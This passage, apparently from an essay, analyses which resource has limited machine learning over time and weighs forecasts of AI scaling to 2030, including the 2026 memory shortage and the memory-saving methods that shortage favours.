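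| recurrent networks to transformers, from 2017 | waiting between steps | not relevant, both ran on the same GPUs | yes, but years earlier |
| pure transformers to hybrids, from 2024 | memory on long texts | unclear, since HBM prices are secret | unclear |

Only the return of neural networks fits the alternation well, and the order of events supports Smola's case. Sevilla and colleagues cite work from 2005 that explained how useful GPUs could be for machine learning, and convolutional networks that ran on GPUs in 2006. By early 2012, months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, four leading speech laboratories had come to agree that deep networks would bring major advances.

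Not everyone adopted GPU computing at once, though. Understanding AI reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

The record is too short to show a repeating cycle, even if every change in it fits the theory. Smola's own history has two changes, from neural networks to kernels and back. If hardware had no influence, and each new method were as likely to suit the scarce resource as not, both changes would fit the theory by chance a quarter of the time. It would take five changes in a row to bring that probability below one in twenty. People also chose the examples after they knew how the story went. The two changes are still enough to suggest that hardware matters.

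### Where neither resource was the limit

Boosted decision trees have been a leading method for tabular data since the early 2000s. The method builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A table of 100,000 rows and 50 columns takes 20 MB at four bytes per entry, so it would have fit in the memory of the median 1990s computer, which had 64 MB by Nordhaus's figures. GPUs completely changed the methods used for images and text, but boosted trees remained a leading method for tables. Kernel machines such as xRFM and some pretrained neural networks now compete with them.

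The likely reason is that neither arithmetic nor memory held these problems back. The columns are already meaningful, so a deep network has less to discover, and a hospital with 5,000 patient records can't produce more on demand. A theory about machine resources explains little about such data, which accounts for a large part of machine learning in business and science.

Image recognition had a long period of the same kind. Before ImageNet, many researchers compared their programs on Caltech 101, a collection Fei-Fei Li had built of about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Its kernel matrix would take 324 MB, while the median computer of 2000–06 had about 2 GB of memory. Li found that programs did better with larger and more varied collections, so labelled images were the scarce resource. Pearce's history of machine learning emphasises another limit, hand-designed features, which a faster chip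 would not have improved.

Some systems were short of several resources at once. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough, and that he would have lacked the images even with a big enough supercomputer. AlexNet was also short of memory, time and data. Li describes its success as the meeting of neural networks, large datasets and GPUs. In that account, several shortages ended together rather than one replacing another.

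The present is no easier to label, because a chatbot can be limited by different resources during prefill and decode, while its developer may also be short of good training examples.

### Why limits move without taking turns

There is still good reason to expect the limit to move. If the parts of a program run one after another, speeding up one part makes the others a larger share of the total time. By Amdahl's law, if a part that takes a fraction p of the time becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster, a speedup that can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

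Take a made-up training run of 100 hours:

| Change | Arithmetic | Memory traffic | Loading examples | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 80 h | 15 h | 5 h | 100 h | arithmetic |
| chip with 10 times the FLOP/s | 8 h | 15 h | 5 h | 28 h | memory traffic |
| method with a fifth of the traffic and 50% more arithmetic | 12 h | 3 h | 5 h | 20 h | arithmetic |
| chip with 4 times the FLOP/s | 3 h | 3 h | 5 h | 11 h | loading examples |

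After the first new chip, adding more FLOP/s would save at most 8 of the 28 hours, so engineers have a reason to reduce memory traffic instead. They often save on memory by using extra compute, which is now plentiful, as in FlashAttention and activation checkpointing. The extra work can make compute the limit again, as in the third row.

Flamm describes a real sequence of this kind in ordinary processors. Until about 2004, smaller transistors let chips run at higher clock speeds, but then the chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Programs could use them only if programmers divided the work into parallel parts, which was hard or impossible for many tasks. Heat then became a problem again, because a chip with many small cores would overheat if they all ran at full speed. One research group projected that by 2018 as much as half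 of a chip might have to stay switched off at any time. The yearly gain of Intel desktop chips on standard integer tests fell from about 58 per cent in the late 1990s to 17 per cent between 2005 and 2016.

The limit in that story went from heat to software and back to heat, so limits can return, but not necessarily on a regular schedule. In the made-up run, if the first chip had 5 times the FLOP/s instead of 10, arithmetic would still have been the largest part, at 16 hours against 15. Whether and where the limit moves depends on the size and order of the improvements.

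A regular rhythm would need arithmetic and memory to take turns improving at steady intervals. Chip manufacturing is the closest thing the industry has to a regular schedule, but Flamm shows that its pace changed. New generations of chip technology came about every three years until the mid-1990s, every two years until 2014, and then more slowly, with a gap approaching four years at Intel. New algorithms don't follow a schedule. Even if chip generations had arrived at a steady pace, that would give no reason for arithmetic and memory to take turns, because smaller transistors make both processors and memory cheaper.

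## What does the pattern suggest for future scaling?

The limiting resource doesn't change on a fixed schedule, so the order of past eras is a poor guide to which resource will run short next. Most forecasters instead start from today's shortage and ask how far current methods of building models can scale before something runs out. Enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### Forecasts that have come due

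Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and similar tasks, and compared each system's error rate with the computation it used. In theory, a network with more parameters than examples has to grow along with its dataset, so computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it should take at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the computation.

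The systems in the papers needed more arithmetic than that. On ImageNet, the amount of arithmetic rose with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much. For object detection, in which a program finds and outlines the things in a photograph, the exponent was around 50.

Thompson and colleagues extended these curves. The best ImageNet system of 2020 misclassified 11.5 per cent of photographs when allowed one guess for each. They estimated that reducing the error rate to 5 per cent would take 100,000 times as much computation and raise the cost from $1 million to about $100 billion. They concluded that progress along these lines would soon be unaffordable. A second type of curve fitted the data about as well, but implied that reaching 5 per cent would take 100 million times the computation of the first estimate.

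On the first type of curve, cutting object detection error from 46.7 to 30 per cent would take a billion times as much computation. By 2023 Zhuofan Zong's group had reached 34 per cent with Co-DETR, whose main network had about 300 million parameters. By interpolation on the curve, that should have taken on the order of 10²⁹ FLOPs, but training a network that small must have used less than a thousandth of that.

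Better methods account for the difference. Thompson and colleagues had allowed for them, and estimated that three years of new algorithms gave the same gain as a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. The later estimate for language models is sixfold a year. Over six years, those rates compound to 100-fold and 47,000-fold. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an error that large in one assumption can make any forecast badly wrong.

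They were right that nobody would pay the projected bills and that the field would have to become far more efficient. They also expected the cost of running more machines for longer to become a barrier, which has not happened yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

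Forecasts that text would run out have a similar record. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the most likely date to 2028, after counting filtered web pages as high-quality text and allowing for training on the same text more than once. The first predicted date has now passed, and models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs need at most a few per cent of the estimated stock of text.

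More modest predictions did better. In 1995 LeCun's group predicted that neural networks would gain on other classifiers in speed and memory as datasets grew, and in 2012 Krizhevsky's group expected better results from faster GPUs and more images. Both groups forecast how a known method would use more of a resource. Thompson and Villalobos had to predict what people would do when a resource became expensive, which is harder.

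### Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the supply of each resource separately, then calculated the largest run each would allow.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
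| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits scaling because every training step has to pass through all the layers in order, forwards and backwards, and a larger model has more layers. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain batch size, extra examples help little.

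Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need only about 200 times the power, because Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. That comes to about 6 GW, compared with roughly 20 GW for all American data centres in 2024.

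Memory is missing from the table because the researchers counted HBM production as part of the chip limit, which is reasonable for training. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would train a model of 41 trillion parameters, which at 18 bytes each would fill the memory of about 4,100 B200s. Finishing the run in six months would take about 7 million B200s, which together have about 1,700 times as much HBM as the parameters need. A shortage of HBM would therefore limit such a run mainly by limiting how many accelerators factories can build.

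The same rule requires 816 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimated stock of public text. Epoch AI reached its higher data figures by adding images, audio and video, and by allowing for web growth and repeated passes over the data. It is uncertain whether a language model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text, so the data limit may be tighter than the table suggests.

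Later work from the same institute, Epoch AI, gives differing forecasts. *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can continue to the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more pessimistic. xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but one to two years is typical, and Meta's planned Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, will take four or five years. The longer a site takes to build, the earlier its owner must commit the money, with less evidence that the next model will repay it.

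Epoch AI's 2026 figures suggest that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. If the world's capacity grew at that rate and the largest training run grew fourfold a year, the run's share of capacity would rise about tenfold in five years. That share has some room to rise, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, but it can't rise indefinitely.

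Developers may also choose to use less compute than they could. If the largest feasible training run grows fourfold a year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs at the end of 2030, it would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in late 2026. That is at least eight times the compute used to train most of this year's Claude models, though the largest runs may be closer to that figure.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a bleaker forecast. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. The 20-to-25-year estimate follows if capabilities track training compute, but Kaplan's account of 2026, in which better algorithms contributed most, counts against that assumption.

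### Memory sold years ahead

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that global DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, up 369 per cent in a year, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Some of that increase reflects a shift towards HBM, which costs more per byte. DRAM prices fell by 12 to 15 per cent a year after 2010, so a rise of that size cancels nine to twelve years of declines at that rate.

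The manufacturers' results show the same thing. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reports that the South Korean company more than quadrupled its revenue in a year. Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that it kept 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit. The American manufacturer Micron's DRAM revenue grew 27 per cent in a single quarter. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes most of that growth to higher prices, since bit shipments rose by only around 5 per cent.

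Customers are responding by booking supply years ahead:

- SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including sales still under negotiation, the company regards its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.
- Micron has 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers pay whether or not they take the chips. Customers have committed $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits. They have already spoken for more than 75 per cent of Micron's 2027 output, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*.
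- Across the industry, manufacturers are putting up to 70 per cent of capacity into such deals, which usually last three to five years, as Han (2026) describes in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*.

*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said prices could more than double that year. Micron has since reached agreements for the vast majority of its 2027 HBM supply at significantly higher prices.

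New factories will not help soon. Micron expects its first new Idaho plant to start producing wafers in mid-2027, the second in late 2028 and the first New York plant in 2030. The company forecasts that the industry's DRAM output, measured in bits, will grow by a little over 20 per cent in each of the next two years. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips keep the same amount of memory per FLOP/s, AI's share of all DRAM would have to double every year. Even starting from a tenth, it would reach four fifths in three years. Well before then, makers of phones and PCs would have to give up most of the memory they use, or accelerators would need to have less memory per FLOP/s.

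The second has started. Some customers are switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones, which SK hynix says lets them build more accelerators from a limited number of layers (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Ninety-six layers make eight 12-layer stacks or twelve 8-layer stacks. A stack has 2,048 wires whatever its height, so the twelve shorter stacks can offer 50% more total bandwidth from the same capacity if the wires run at the same speed. The shortage is thus pushing accelerators towards less capacity per stack, with less effect on bandwidth.

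SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, but memory makers profit when customers believe such forecasts. Customers who fear a shortage may also order more than they need, which could account for some of the requests that the company says exceed twice what it can supply. To hedge against a glut, SK hynix is building new factory shells early but will open clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand appears. Prices more than quadrupled while shipments barely changed, so prices could fall as sharply if AI companies cut their orders.

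### Scaling, new ideas or better algorithms?

Most people who expect continued scaling argue, like Epoch AI's researchers, that more compute has reliably produced better models and that the physical inputs are available. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has made the best-known case against relying on pretraining. In a December 2024 lecture, he compared training text to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and said that pretraining as people knew it would end. A year later, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field was leaving an age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, and returning to an age of research, but now with large computers.

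The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's published losses support his view for the period up to late 2025, when most of its gains came from stages after pretraining. The faster fall in loss in 2026, if real, is evidence against his view.

In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues more broadly that the link between training compute and performance has become unreliable. She points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute and four times the text. The likely explanation is better data and methods. A poor balance between model size and data can't explain the result, because Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens were almost exactly the number the 20-token rule gives for a model of its size.

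A Falcon-sized model trained with Meta's data and methods would almost certainly have beaten Llama 3 8B, as Meta's own larger models did, so comparing Falcon with Llama 3 8B doesn't show that compute has stopped helping. Comparisons between models from different years combine the effects of compute and methods, and methods were improving quickly.

Kaplan and others who credit algorithms most would agree with much of Hooker's essay, but they still want more compute for experiments. The dispute is largely about whether ideas or experiments are scarcer. If experiments are scarcer, a company with more chips finds better algorithms sooner, so algorithmic progress also depends partly on hardware. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample because it found new methods with GPUs limited by export controls, but it could also build on a decade of published results from richer laboratories.

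Pearce's forecast is closer to Sutskever's. In *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, he argues that human-written text puts a hard limit on what a system can learn, and guesses that the next kind of system will depend on people less directly, perhaps by learning from interaction with them.

### Methods for a machine short of memory

If arithmetic stays plentiful while memory and good training text stay scarce, methods that repeat computation on the same stored numbers should become more common. Some of these methods need less memory capacity but use more bandwidth.

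The most direct way to use more compute without more memory is to run the same layers several times instead of storing more layers. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a two-layer network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its draft answer. It solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, and 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2, beating many general language models then available that had thousands of times as many parameters. It was trained specifically on such puzzles and could do nothing else.

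The looped model's 7 million parameters take 28 MB at four bytes each. They fit in a GPU's on-chip caches, so the loops need hardly any traffic to HBM. A large language model would be too big to get that benefit. Running a 10 GB block of layers four times takes a quarter of the memory that four separate blocks would, but when the model writes an answer for one user, the chip still reads 40 GB from memory for every token.

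Longer reasoning at inference also needs no extra parameters. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked problems. Whenever it was about to stop early, their program added the word "Wait" and the model kept reasoning. This raised its score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two problems out of 30. The reasoning models that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning are stronger evidence that longer reasoning helps.

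The model writes this reasoning during decode, which requires memory bandwidth. With Llama 3.1 8B, 20,000 tokens of reasoning add 2.6 GB to each user's KV cache. Longer reasoning therefore suits a machine that has too little memory for a larger model but enough bandwidth to run a small one for a long time.

Models can also make their own training examples. In 2025 Andrew Zhao's group published Absolute Zero, in which a 7-billion-parameter model invents small programming problems and tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The group used no human-written problems. Although all the practice was in programming, average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general model and 15.2 for one specialised in code. This method addresses a shortage of data only where a program can check the answers, and it requires the model to generate its practice material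 by decoding.

The remaining method moves knowledge out of HBM. The chip calculates with most of a model's parameters whenever it reads them, but it only needs to look up facts stored in a table. In January 2026 DeepSeek introduced Engram, which uses the last few tokens of the text as an address to fetch a stored vector from a large table. A 27-billion-parameter model with such a table scored 5 points higher on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks than a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek could also keep a 100-billion-parameter table in a server's ordinary memory with a slowdown of less than 3 per cent. The slowdown is small because each token needs only a few entries, and the program can work out from the text which ones to fetch before the GPU needs them.

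The price rises of 2026 have made ordinary memory a less attractive fallback, so flash storage is the obvious next step. SK hynix already treats KV caches as a new source of demand for flash. But the shortage has begun to spread to flash, the cheaper storage that was meant to relieve it. Micron's quarterly revenue from flash drives for data centres reached nearly $10 billion, more than ten times the figure a year earlier, and its flash prices rose by about 30 per cent from the previous quarter.

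### Signs that the limit is moving

No single figure would settle which resource is scarcest, but several would show a change early.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM price per bit | about 4.5 times last year's | a fall faster than that of computing would mean capacity is easing |
| Layers per HBM stack | some buyers moving from 12 to 8 | a return to taller stacks would also mean capacity is easing |
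| Ridge point of general-purpose GPUs | 281 FLOP per byte on a B200 | a steady rise would make more work bandwidth-limited |
| Extra price of output tokens over input tokens | output costs more | a narrower gap would suggest that decode is less short of bandwidth |
| Passes through the same text in large runs | enough fresh text for runs under 10²⁶ FLOPs | many passes would point to a data limit |
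| Compute behind the best models | most 2026 Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOPs | a jump would suggest that arithmetic is again the best thing to buy |

Each of these signals can mislead on its own, since output prices also reflect what customers will pay, and a ridge point can rise because a chip is meant only for training. It would be more convincing if several signals agreed, for instance if HBM prices fell while buyers returned to taller stacks.

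Even good measurements would not be enough to predict when shortages will begin or end, or how capable future models will be. Villalobos's group moved its projected date for running out of text by at least two years when it revised a few assumptions, and the end of the memory shortage depends on orders that customers have yet to place. Scaling laws predict loss, and a lower loss did not make GPT-4.5 more capable than o3.

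Resource ratios also can't predict inventions. In 2016 a forecaster could have known the NVIDIA P100's exact speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, and that recurrent networks left much of the chip idle, but couldn't have worked out from this that attention would replace them.
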